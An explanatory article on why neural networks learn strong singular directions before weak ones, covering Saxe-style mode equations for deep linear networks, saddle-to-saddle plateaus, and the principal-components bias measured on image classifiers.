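# Why neural networks learn some singular directions faster than others, and what the top direction does

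## Singular values, singular directions and what it means to learn one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as the correct labels for photographs. Most of the parameters sit in weight matrices, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. A few pieces become strong early in training, while others stay close to their starting strength for a long time. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) observed that the largest singular values grew disproportionately in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models.

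### A layer as a matrix

A layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers h, by a weight matrix W to get z = Wh. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, ReLU (the rectified linear unit), to each entry of z. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs, ReLU(z), are the layer's features and become the next layer's input. The first layer's input is the image itself, as a list of pixel values. A network without the nonlinear step is a deep linear network. Its matrices multiply together into a single matrix, so it can represent only linear functions, but its training is simple enough to analyze exactly.

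Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and this weight matrix:

```
W = | 1.2  0.4 |
    | 1.1  1.2 |
```

The input (0.8, 0.6) gives the output (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 times (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.4, −0.3), which is 0.5 times (0.8, −0.6). Both inputs have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and the same holds for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) on the output side. Every matrix has such a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the SVD finds them. With v for an input direction, u for an output direction and σ for the strength, or singular value, the decomposition reads

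W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. All its rows are multiples of one row, so it has rank one. In the example:

```
| 1.2  0.4 |   | 0.96  0.72 |   |  0.24  -0.32 |
| 1.1  1.2 | = | 1.28  0.96 | + | -0.18   0.24 |
                 strength 2       strength 0.5
```

An input such as (1, 0) has a component of 0.8 along the first input direction and 0.6 along the second. The layer doubles the first component and halves the second, giving an output of (1.2, 1.1). W turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.5.

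A singular direction is one such pair of u and v, and the top direction is the pair with the largest singular value. The list of singular values, here 2 and 0.5, is the matrix's spectrum, which effective rank and similar measures summarize in a single number. If the two values were equal, any rotated pair of perpendicular inputs would work equally well, so it makes sense to talk about a particular direction only when its singular value is clearly different from the values next to it.

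### Learning a direction

Suppose a linear network starts with weights near zero and has to learn to output Mx for every input x, where M is the example matrix. A mode is a singular direction of M, tracked through training together with its singular value, which is the strength the task requires. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) measure a mode's current strength as uᵀAv, where A is the product of all the network's weight matrices. The network has fully learned the mode when this strength equals the singular value. The learned fraction is the current strength divided by the singular value.

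Partway through training the network might hold

```
A = | 0.888  0.616 |
    | 1.134  0.888 |
```

The strengths along the two modes are then 1.8 and 0.05, and the learned fractions are 90 and 10 per cent. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance), the average squared error has already dropped by 94 per cent from its value at A = 0. Judging by the error alone, training would look almost finished, even though the weaker mode has barely begun to be learned. The learning-speed imbalance is the spread in the time that different modes take to reach the same learned fraction.

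A real classifier has no given matrix M, so Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, take the modes from the data. They sum yxᵀ over the training set, where x is an example's input and y is its target vector. The modes are the singular directions of this input-output correlation matrix. For whitened inputs, the matrix contains everything about the data that affects a linear network's learning. With ten classes it has ten rows, so there are at most ten modes. For a nonlinear network, Saxe and colleagues computed the same kind of matrix from the network's own outputs and measured its strength along the fixed directions of the data. The network's own singular directions may differ from these during training, which is one reason to state which matrix a "top direction" belongs to.

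### How training moves the weights

Training reduces a number called the loss. Squared loss is half the squared distance between the network's output and the target. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, converts the outputs into probabilities that sum to one (the softmax function), then takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1.

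The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. If the step size is too large, the weights overshoot in directions where the loss curves sharply, and the loss can grow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the batch size.

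Momentum replaces the current gradient with a sum of current and past gradients in which older ones count less. At the common setting of 0.9, a constant gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one across the batch, then applies a scale and an offset that are learned in training. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, trains networks with batch normalisation before every ReLU but leaves it out of the formulas for simplicity.

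### Five kinds of direction

For a single image, the gradient of a layer's weights is the rank-one matrix δhᵀ, where h is the list of features entering the layer and δ, the backpropagated error, measures how the loss changes with each entry of z. In the last layer under cross-entropy, δ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes probability 0.1 has an error of −0.9 on the correct class and 0.1 on each of the others. The gradient for a batch is the average of these products. The products don't usually form an SVD of that average, because the features of different images are rarely perpendicular.

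Writers use "the top direction" for at least five different things.

| Object | Matrix | What its top direction marks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | W, one layer | The input pattern the layer amplifies most, with the output it produces |
| Gradient or update | G, same shape as W | The largest rank-one part of the next change to the layer |
| Features | H, one row per image | The combination of units with the largest total activation |
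| Input images (principal components) | Pixels, one row per image, average image subtracted | The pixel pattern along which images vary most |
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss, one row per weight | The joint change of the weights along which the loss curves most sharply |

A layer's weights are its starting weights plus all the updates so far, so the singular directions of W build up from those of many gradients. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, found that the singular structure of trained weights aligns with features derived from the gradient, and traced this to the weight changes that SGD makes. At any one moment, though, the weights and the gradient can have different top directions. In the example above, suppose the network is a single matrix A. Its gradient under squared loss is A − M, which has strength 0.2 along the first mode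 and 0.45 along the second, so the gradient's top direction is already the second mode while the weights' top direction is the first.

Under plain SGD, the update has the same singular directions as the gradient. Momentum mixes in earlier gradients. Muon, a recent optimiser, keeps the singular directions of its update matrix but sets all the singular values to about one.

Each gradient is a sum of products δhᵀ, so its input directions are combinations of the features entering the layer. The gradient therefore cannot add a pattern to the weights that no image produces in those features. The principal components of the images are the simplest case of feature directions, because the images are the features entering the first layer. In deeper layers, the feature directions depend on the weights of earlier layers and change during training. Papyan traced the largest outlier in feature spectra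 to the overall mean, so if the mean is not subtracted, the top direction of a feature matrix may be little more than the average activation.

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026), a study of language models, centres features before computing their spectrum. It describes feature spectra as showing "where representation variance lives" and gradient spectra as showing "how concentrated the update is". For a given weight matrix, it computes the gradient spectrum from a matrix with one row per held-out validation sequence. Each row holds that sequence's whole gradient for the weight matrix, so the singular values are not those of G.

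An eigenvector of the Hessian, unlike a singular direction of W, has an entry for every weight. For a layer that maps a 784-pixel image to 256 units, the eigenvector has 784 × 256 = 200,704 entries, while a singular direction needs only 784 + 256 = 1,040. One can reshape the eigenvector into a matrix, but the result need not have rank one.

In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2024) propose a theory in which nearly all of these directions come from the average features of each class near the end of training. They analyse a model that treats the features entering the last few layers as free variables, under squared loss and a penalty on large weights. At the best solution, all images of a class have the same features. The class averages then give the singular directions of each weight matrix, and products of class averages give the top eigenvectors of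 each layer's Hessian. With ten classes there are 100 of these eigenvectors, and the gradient of the loss, leaving out the penalty, is made up of only the ten products that pair a class with itself. On MNIST, in a network with a 20-layer convolutional front end, they found the predicted 100 outlying eigenvalues and a gradient concentrated on the expected ten products, with some residual noise.

All ten nonzero singular values of a weight matrix are equal in that solution. So, at least in this idealised model, a network can have a strong top direction during training but no top direction at the end. The theory describes only the end of training, so the order in which the network learns directions needs a separate explanation.

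### The datasets and networks

Most experiments on these questions use image classifiers small enough that researchers can compute full SVDs many times during a run. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format with pictures of clothing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for MNIST, and its class depends much less on which pixels are bright.

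A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of the layers described above, with every unit connected to every unit in the previous layer. Papyan's MLP has eight layers with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, and many experiments use two or three much narrower layers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains an MLP and two CNNs on CIFAR-10. The CNNs are LeNet-5, an early, very small network, and the deeper VGG-16.

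The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-way array, so taking an SVD requires flattening them into a matrix first. For example, 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over 32 incoming channels become a matrix of 64 rows and 288 columns. This matrix's singular values generally differ from those of the convolution acting on an image, so comparisons between papers have to account for which ones each paper reports.

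### Two questions

In the solvable linear case, Saxe and colleagues showed that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, apart from a slowly varying logarithm. The mode of strength 0.5 in the example would therefore take roughly four times as long as the mode of strength 2. The optimiser also affects the speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives that, in deep linear networks, an idealised relative of Muon moves all modes at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first.

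It is harder to tell whether the top direction slows the others or is only learned first, because the learning curves can look the same in both cases. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, each mode has one vector of weights leading into the hidden layer and another leading out. One term in the equations pulls a mode towards its target strength. Another makes different modes repel each other, and it is zero when their vectors are perpendicular in the hidden layer. If training starts from such weights, the modes "do not compete, or even interact with each other", so removing the strong mode from the example would not change how fast the weak one is learned.

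Random starting weights are not perpendicular in this way, but Saxe and colleagues found that the solution for independent modes still approximated their simulations reasonably well when the weights began small. The 2025 survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* leaves open whether modes are still learned one after another when all of them are coupled.

The directions' independence in these equations also depends on taking very small steps. In practice, all directions usually share one step size, and the most sharply curved direction limits how large it can be. A dominant direction could therefore slow the others even if no term in the equations linked them.

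## Why stronger directions are learned first in linear networks

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of a linear network with two weight matrices, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. The loss is squared error, the inputs are whitened, and the steps are so small that the weights follow a smooth path, known as gradient flow. Let M be the input-output correlation matrix, averaged over the training examples. The weights then change at the rates

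dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

The bracket is the part of M that the network has not yet learned. In each equation, the other layer's weights multiply it, so when both layers' weights are small, both change slowly even if the error is large.

### One equation per mode

Let vᵢ and uᵢ be the input and output directions of mode i, and λᵢ its target strength. The first layer maps vᵢ to a pattern over the hidden units, aᵢ = W₁vᵢ. A second hidden pattern, bᵢ = W₂ᵀuᵢ, determines the network's output along uᵢ. The mode's current strength θᵢ is the dot product aᵢ·bᵢ. In these terms the first equation becomes

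daᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − θᵢ)bᵢ − Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ, where j runs over all the other modes

and the equation for bᵢ is the same with the letters a and b swapped. The sum is the repulsion between modes, which vanishes when their hidden patterns are perpendicular to one another.

Saxe and colleagues start the weights in that arrangement, with aᵢ = bᵢ. Each vector then changes only along its own direction, so the arrangement lasts through training. Since θ = a·a, its rate of change is 2θ(λ − θ). The 2 affects only the unit of time, and counting time in units half as long removes it:

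dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the equation in this form, together with its solution for a mode that starts at strength θ₀:

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

The factor λ − θ is the strength still to be learned. The factor θ arises because the two layers multiply each other. Each layer has strength √θ along the mode and grows at a rate proportional to the other's strength. The factor θ is specific to gradient descent.

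### The S-shaped curve

While the strength θ is small, λ − θ is nearly λ, so θ grows exponentially, by a factor of e^λ per unit of time. That factor is 55 for a target of λ = 4 and only 1.28 for λ = 0.25. Growth is fastest at θ = λ/2. As θ approaches λ, the gap λ − θ shrinks exponentially, also at rate λ. θ therefore follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a long flat start.

Setting θ = λ/2 in the solution gives the time a mode takes to reach half its target, ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ. Suppose three modes start at 0.001 and have targets 4, 1 and 0.25.

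| Target λ | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.52 | 2.07 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 4.71 | 6.91 | 9.10 |
| 0.25 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 30.9 |

The weakest target is one-sixteenth the size of the strongest, but its mode takes only 10.6 times as long to get halfway. The ratio is below 16 because the time also includes a logarithmic factor, which is smaller for the weakest target because the starting value of 0.001 is closer, in relative terms, to 0.25 than to 4.

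The climb from 10 to 90 per cent lasts 4.39/λ whatever the starting strength, but the wait before it is longer when the mode starts weaker. If the mode with target 4 began at one millionth, it would reach half its target at time 3.80 instead of 2.07, but its climb would still take 1.10. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show that the climb's share of the total learning time goes to zero as the starting weights shrink. A learning curve can therefore look like a sudden jump even though neither the data nor the step size changed.

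### With one layer, all modes arrive together

A network with a single weight matrix can represent the same functions as a two-layer network, but no second layer multiplies its gradient, so each mode follows dθ/dt = λ − θ. Starting from zero, the mode's strength is λ(1 − e^(−t)), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The learned fraction, 1 − e^(−t), doesn't depend on λ, so all three modes in the example reach half their targets at t = 0.69.

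In a single-layer linear network trained on whitened data, a strong mode moves faster than a weak one in absolute terms because it has further to go. But both cover the same fraction of their distance in the same time, so the learning-speed imbalance is zero. On whitened data, the imbalance therefore comes from multiplying weight matrices together, although the differences in mode strength come from the data.

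### Deeper networks

For L layers with equal strengths along each mode, the strength of the whole network along that mode is the product of L equal factors. Each layer's growth contains the other L − 1 factors. Adding up the layers gives

dθ/dt = Lθ^(2−2/L)(λ − θ)

With L = 1 this is the one-layer equation. With L = 2 it is the earlier equation with the 2 put back, so its learning times are half those in the table above. Integrating the equation from the same start of 0.001 gives these times to half the target:

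| Layers | λ = 4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | Slowest ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.14 | 34.5 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 15.5 | 60.9 | 15.5 |

Small modes take longer to grow in deeper networks because the factor θ^(2−2/L) is smaller for them. At θ = 0.001, the factor is 0.001 with two layers, 0.0001 with three and 0.00003 with four. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, work out how long a mode takes to escape from a very small starting size θ₀. With one layer, there is no delay that depends on θ₀. With two layers, the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, and with more than two it grows as a power of 1/θ₀. Reducing θ₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds 3.45/λ to the delay with two layers and makes it roughly ten times as long with three.

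These times assume the same step size at every depth, which would not be stable in practice. In the supplement to their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues give each depth a step size close to its own stability limit. For a mode with target 1 and a starting value of 0.02, they find that extra depth slows training only modestly and the learning curve stays S-shaped. That starting value is fairly large, and the power-law delay would matter more with a much smaller one. In either case, the big qualitative change comes from going from one layer to two.

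### Low rank on the way, and plateaus in the loss

At time 4 in the two-layer example, the three strengths are 4.00, 0.05 and 0.003. The product W₂W₁ is almost exactly rank one, and no rank-one matrix would fit M appreciably better. From about time 10 to time 13, the product is close to rank two. The network passes through the best low-rank approximations of its target in order of increasing rank.

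M has low rank only temporarily here. When the data determine every entry of M, the squared loss has a single minimum at any depth, as Sabanayagam and Lucey note, and that minimum contains all three modes. Gradient descent favours low rank by delaying new modes, but it removes unwanted ones very slowly. With two layers, a mode with target zero that starts at 0.001 takes 1,000 units of time to halve, while the weakest real mode in the example is 90 per cent learned by time 31.

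The loss also falls in stages. With whitened inputs, it is half the sum of (λ − θ)² over the modes, plus a constant that no linear network can remove. Without the constant, the loss falls from 84 to 8 per cent of its starting value between times 1.5 and 2.5, as the network learns the mode with target 4. Between times 3 and 4 it falls only from 6.0 to 5.6 per cent. It then drops to about 0.4 per cent as the network learns the mode with target 1, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the weakest mode.

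Each plateau is a stretch of training near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. All weights equal to zero is one such point, because each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor. The best rank-one and rank-two solutions are also saddle points. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyses how training moves from one saddle to the next. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially along every mode, at a rate set by the mode's strength in M. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time those along the top mode reach a size of about one, those along the next mode are only about ε^(1−λ₂/λ₁). With ε = 0.001 and a second mode half as strong, that is 0.03. The weights are then nearly rank one, and rank-one weights in a linear network stay rank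 one under gradient flow. Training therefore approaches the rank-one saddle, slows down near it, and leaves along the strongest remaining mode.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account's predictions about the plateaus in simulations with three modes. Bringing the singular values closer together shortened the plateaus, and making the values equal removed all but the initial plateau, since the network then learned every mode at once. Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, while adding hidden units changed little. Less expectedly, starting from large low-rank weights, far from any saddle, still produced plateaus after an initial exponential drop in the loss. So learning can happen in stages without small starting weights, as long as the weights begin close to low rank.

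### The top mode takes nothing from the others

In the aligned model, each mode learns independently, because its equation contains only its own strength and target. If the top target in the example were 8 instead of 4, that mode would reach half its target at time 1.12, and the other two would still reach half of theirs at 6.91 and 22.1. The mode with target 0.25 grows from the first step rather than starting after the stronger modes finish, but for a long time it is too small to affect the loss noticeably, so the loss curve can plateau while it grows.

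Plateaus and strict ordering therefore aren't evidence that a dominant direction slows the others. To show interference, one would have to change the strong direction and find that the weak one's learning curve changes too.

Individual predictions may not improve steadily, even though the modes are independent. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this in the 2018 paper with a linear network that learns properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In their simulation, all four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. The four singular values are then in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1. The strongest mode covers what all the items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the two equal ones separate canary from salmon and oak from rose, so the network learns the broad distinctions first.

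The network's prediction that a salmon can fly should be zero, but it rises at first. Learning the shared mode raises it to a quarter of the correct value for the canary, because one item in four can fly. The animal–plant mode raises it to a half, and only the canary–salmon mode brings it back to zero. The prediction gets worse for a while even though every mode is moving directly towards its target. Because the error on one class can grow during training without interference between modes, such growth is only weak evidence of interference.

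### Measured learning times

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, measured these times in small two-layer linear networks by counting the SGD steps each mode's learned fraction needed to pass a given value. The networks learned regression tasks with two or five inputs and the same number of outputs. Each target matrix had preset singular values but was otherwise random. The inputs were Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, so the whitening assumption held.

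Stronger modes needed fewer steps. A mode with a target 50 times smaller took about 9 times as long, whereas it would take 50 times as long if time were inversely proportional to strength. The logarithm in the half-time formula may account for the gap. If both modes start at about 28 per cent of the weaker target, the formula gives a ratio of 9. Random initial weights can easily be that large relative to a weak target, but they are also unaligned, and the experiment does not separate the effects of size and misalignment.

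Rabinowitz found the same order with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, and in a small ReLU network with ten units per hidden layer. The order disappeared in a recurrent network that he had trained on many such regression problems until it could solve a new one from a short list of examples, with its weights frozen. This network took only 1.05 times as long to learn the mode with the 50 times smaller target. Strong-first learning is thus a consequence of how gradient descent changes weights, not of the regression task itself.

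### What each assumption contributes

When the inputs are whitened, the modes differ in the data only in their target strengths. Images are far from white, so their variance differs greatly between input directions. If the variances are unequal but the inputs' principal directions match the modes' input directions, the modes still learn independently, and each mode's speed also depends on the input variance along its direction.

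Alignment removes the coupling term, but random weights are only roughly aligned. Two random patterns over 100 hidden units typically have a cosine of around 0.1 in size. While the weights are small, a changes in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so their sum grows and their difference shrinks. Training from a small random start therefore brings each mode's two patterns together. Saxe and colleagues add that the remaining coupling between modes decays during training, but in their 2013 simulations with random starts, competition between modes delayed learning. The aligned model is therefore an approximation that predicts learning too early, at least in linear networks. Whether alignment holds in real classifiers has to be tested by experiment.

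Balance means that both layers have the same strength along a mode. Let the strengths be c and d, so that θ = cd. Gradient flow keeps c² − d² constant, so an initial imbalance never goes away. If k is the size of that difference, the equation, with the factor 2 kept, becomes

dθ/dt = √(k² + 4θ²)(λ − θ)

When k = 0, the layers are balanced. When k is much larger than the targets, the square root is nearly k for every mode, so all modes approach their targets at nearly the same rate, as in a one-layer network. Unequal layers can therefore remove the differences in learning speed, even in a two-layer network.

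In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues study a network whose first layer begins with equal singular values √(2γ), where γ sets the scale, and whose second layer begins at zero. The network reaches the same final input-output map for every γ, but the final singular values of its first layer depend on γ. For target singular values of 4, 1 and 0.25, their formula gives first-layer values of 2.00, 1.01 and 0.51 when γ is 0.01, and 0.14 for the unused directions. When γ is 10, the values are 4.56, 4.48 and 4.47, and 4.47 for the unused directions. The spectrum is then nearly flat, so the singular values of a single layer may not show clearly which modes the network has learned.

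The long wait comes from the small starting value, and a larger one can change the order in which the modes are learned. Starting the three balanced modes at 0.1 instead of 0.001 gives half-times of 0.92, 2.20 and 1.62. The weakest mode reaches half its target before the middle one because it starts at 40 per cent of its target of 0.25. The usual order returns by the 90 per cent mark, which the middle mode reaches at 4.39 and the weakest at 10.4. A ranking by learned fraction therefore depends on the threshold unless the weights start well below the weakest target. Zhang and colleagues find that the stages generally vanish with large random weights in all directions.

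With squared loss, the missing strength is exactly λ − θ. Cross-entropy has no such fixed target. Varre and colleagues report, from earlier work by Ji and Telgarsky, that the weights of linear classifiers grow without limit under this loss, so a learned fraction needs some other reference value. The early phase is still much the same. While the weights are near zero, the errors barely change, and the weights grow exponentially along the singular directions of the average product of error and input. Once a strong mode has grown enough to shift the probabilities, it changes the errors on individual images, which also drive every other mode. Under cross-entropy, modes can therefore affect one another even with whitened inputs and perfectly aligned weights.

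## How the statistics of the images set the learning speed

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the variance in a set of images lies along a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness. These unequal variances make even a network with a single weight matrix learn some directions faster than others. On whitened data, such a network learns all directions at the same speed.

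### One layer, unequal variances

Let dⱼ be the variance of the inputs along their j-th principal component, and let wⱼ be the weights that multiply this component, one for each output. Under squared loss, gradient descent with step size η makes the update

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η(dⱼwⱼ − mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the average product of the target vector and the j-th component. The update is zero when wⱼ equals mⱼ/dⱼ, the best value. Subtracting this value from both sides shows that the error eⱼ, the distance still to go, follows

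eⱼ ← (1 − ηdⱼ)eⱼ

The labels enter only through mⱼ. They determine where the weights end up, but the factor 1 − ηdⱼ depends on the images and the step size alone. With a step size of 0.01, three components with different variances behave as follows:

| Variance d | Error left after one step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 6,931 |

A larger step size would not help the slow third component much. At step sizes above 0.02, the error along the first component grows at every step, so raising the step size can cut the third component's halving time only to about 3,500 steps.

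An error eⱼ in the weights along component j adds ½dⱼeⱼ² to the loss, where dⱼ is the component's variance. For equal errors, the component with variance 0.01 contributes one ten-thousandth as much as the one with variance 100. The loss can therefore nearly stop falling while the weights along the weak components have hardly moved. This matters only if the weak components carry information about the class.

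### The principal-components bias in deep linear networks

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) proved that wide deep linear networks behave in nearly the same way early in training. The two-layer model had a long wait because its weights started near zero. Hacohen and Weinshall instead start the weights at close to the usual size, so each layer roughly preserves the length of the vectors passing through it.

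In a very wide network of this kind, the factors by which the other layers multiply a layer's gradient are close to the identity matrix. Each of the L layers then contributes the same change that a one-layer network would make, and the error along component j shrinks by the factor 1 − ηLdⱼ per step. After t steps, with λⱼ standing for this factor, the network's overall weights along the component are approximately

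λⱼᵗ × (starting weights) + (1 − λⱼᵗ) × (best weights)

The influence of the random starting weights fades at the same rate as the weights approach their best values, and this rate is highest along the top principal component of the images. Five layers act like one layer with a step size five times as large, so depth speeds up every direction by the same factor here. In networks with tiny starting weights, depth instead widens the gaps between modes.

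The theorem holds for a limited early period, given a wide enough network and a small enough step size. A second theorem covers a longer period, in which the factors from the layers above have drifted away from the identity but those from the layers below have not, and the variance dⱼ still controls convergence along each component. In ten five-layer networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, the factors from above drifted around the time the networks reached their best test accuracy, and the factors from below hardly changed. Hacohen and Weinshall also proved a weaker result for the early training of a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

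This principal-components bias does not depend on the labels. Randomly reassigning all the labels would leave the speeds in Hacohen and Weinshall's theorem unchanged, but it would completely change the modes of Saxe and colleagues, which come from the input-output correlation matrix. Saxe and colleagues also assume whitened inputs, which makes every dⱼ equal and so removes the principal-components bias.

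Which analysis applies depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose a mode has correlation strength m and its input direction is a principal component with variance d. In a two-layer network with small, aligned weights, the mode's strength θ grows at the rate 2θ(m − dθ), so its early growth depends on m and therefore on the labels. In a wide network with weights of ordinary size, the rate depends on d alone. Real classifiers don't exactly meet either set of assumptions.

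### Tests on image classifiers

Hacohen and Weinshall first trained ten five-layer linear networks to separate the cats from the dogs in CIFAR-10. The training conditions were ordinary, with cross-entropy loss, SGD and 1,024 units per layer, which is fewer than the 3,072 values in each image. They multiplied each network's matrices together to get one set of weights, then expressed those weights in the principal components of the images. Along the top components, the weights sooner approached those of the best linear classifier, and the ten networks sooner came to agree with each other.

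The best weights are usually smaller along the top components, so a network starting near zero has a shorter distance to cover there, which could have explained the learning order. In a version of the experiment with squared loss, dividing each distance by its largest value during training did not change the order.

A nonlinear network has no single matrix to inspect, so they turned to the test images. The method has three steps:

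1. Compute the principal components of the images.
2. Replace each test image with its projection onto the first P components, which discards everything else in it.
3. Train the network on ordinary images and, as training proceeds, measure its accuracy on the projected test images.

They applied it to an ensemble of 100 small VGG networks with eight convolutional layers each (the caption of their plot gives ten networks, not 100). The networks learned to tell apart five kinds of small mammal from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, using 2,500 images for training and 500 for testing. On test images reduced to 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fell. With 100 or 1,000 components it kept rising, and it rose for longer with 1,000. Ten deeper VGG-19 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, gave similar results.

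The curves can fall even if the networks keep what they learned about the top components. Once a network uses, say, the 200th component, a projected image that lacks it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and that alone can lower accuracy. The timing of the peaks is more informative. With ten components, the networks reached their best accuracy within a few epochs.

The same pattern appears in the order in which networks learn individual images. For each cat or dog image, Hacohen and Weinshall found the smallest number of leading components that a linear classifier needed to label it correctly. They also measured how early 100 small VGG networks learned the image, using the share of networks and epochs in which the label was right. The two measures had a correlation of −0.93, so the networks tended to learn an image earlier if it needed fewer components.

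They also multiplied either the strongest or the weakest 1.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's components (about 46 of 3,072) by ten before training. Stopping training early helped more when they amplified the weakest components. The bias predicts this if those components are mostly noise, since the network would learn them last.

### Whitened images and shuffled labels

Whitening the images is a more direct test. Hacohen and Weinshall used ZCA whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance and then rotates the result back into pixels. In linear networks, the weights along all components then converged at the same pace. Separately trained groups of linear networks learned natural images in almost the same order, but the correlation between the groups' learning orders dropped sharply on whitened images.

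With two groups of ten nonlinear VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whitening reduced the agreement in learning order much less overall, but halved it among the 20 per cent of images that the networks learned fastest. Pixel variance therefore explains only part of the order in these networks, mostly at the start of training. The deeper layers may produce the rest, because whitening the pixels equalises the input to the first layer only, and features further up can still have strong directions, such as a large mean.

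Whitening also showed why networks take longer to fit randomly shuffled labels than the true ones. The labels affect how much a network relies on each component, not how fast it learns along that component. True classes correlate with the top components of natural images, while shuffled labels force a network to use the weak ones too. Two-layer linear networks learned shuffled labels more slowly on natural images, but after whitening, the convergence rates for true and shuffled labels were identical.

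For nonlinear networks, Hacohen and Weinshall built datasets in which they controlled which components mattered. They reduced two-class images to P components, found the best linear separator, and switched the label of every image on the wrong side of it. They made a second set of datasets the same way, but shuffled the labels first. With P = 500, the final labels had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones when the procedure started from real labels and 0.06 when it started from shuffled ones. Small VGG networks learned the data faster when P was 10 than when it was 50, and faster at 50 than at 500. Starting from real or shuffled labels made little difference to the speed.

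### One strong input direction

With small starting weights, the labels and the input variances jointly affect the learning speed. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, solved the spiked covariance model. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike μ, where the variance is 1 + ρ. The target is a single number, β·x, where β has length one, and A is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. A network with one output has only one of Saxe's modes, yet it learns in two phases.

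While the weights are tiny, they grow along the input-output correlation, which is β + ρAμ. In the main simulation, ρ = 20 and A = 0.3. The target β is then 73 degrees from the spike, but the correlation is only 9 degrees from it, so the network first learns a direction close to the spike. The length of the correlation vector sets the growth rate, which is 6.4 here and would be 1 without the spike. If this S-shaped growth finished before anything else happened, 29 per cent of the initial loss would remain.

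In the second phase, the weights turn towards β by growing in a second direction, perpendicular to the first, along which the initial correlation with the target is zero. This growth is driven by the covariance between the two directions in the inputs, multiplied by what the network has already learned along the first. There is no such growth, and so only one phase, if the inputs have no spike or if β is exactly parallel or perpendicular to it. The speed of the second phase depends on the data variance along the second direction, which is 1.4 in this example. A simulation with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and starting weights scaled by 0.00001 followed the predicted path closely.

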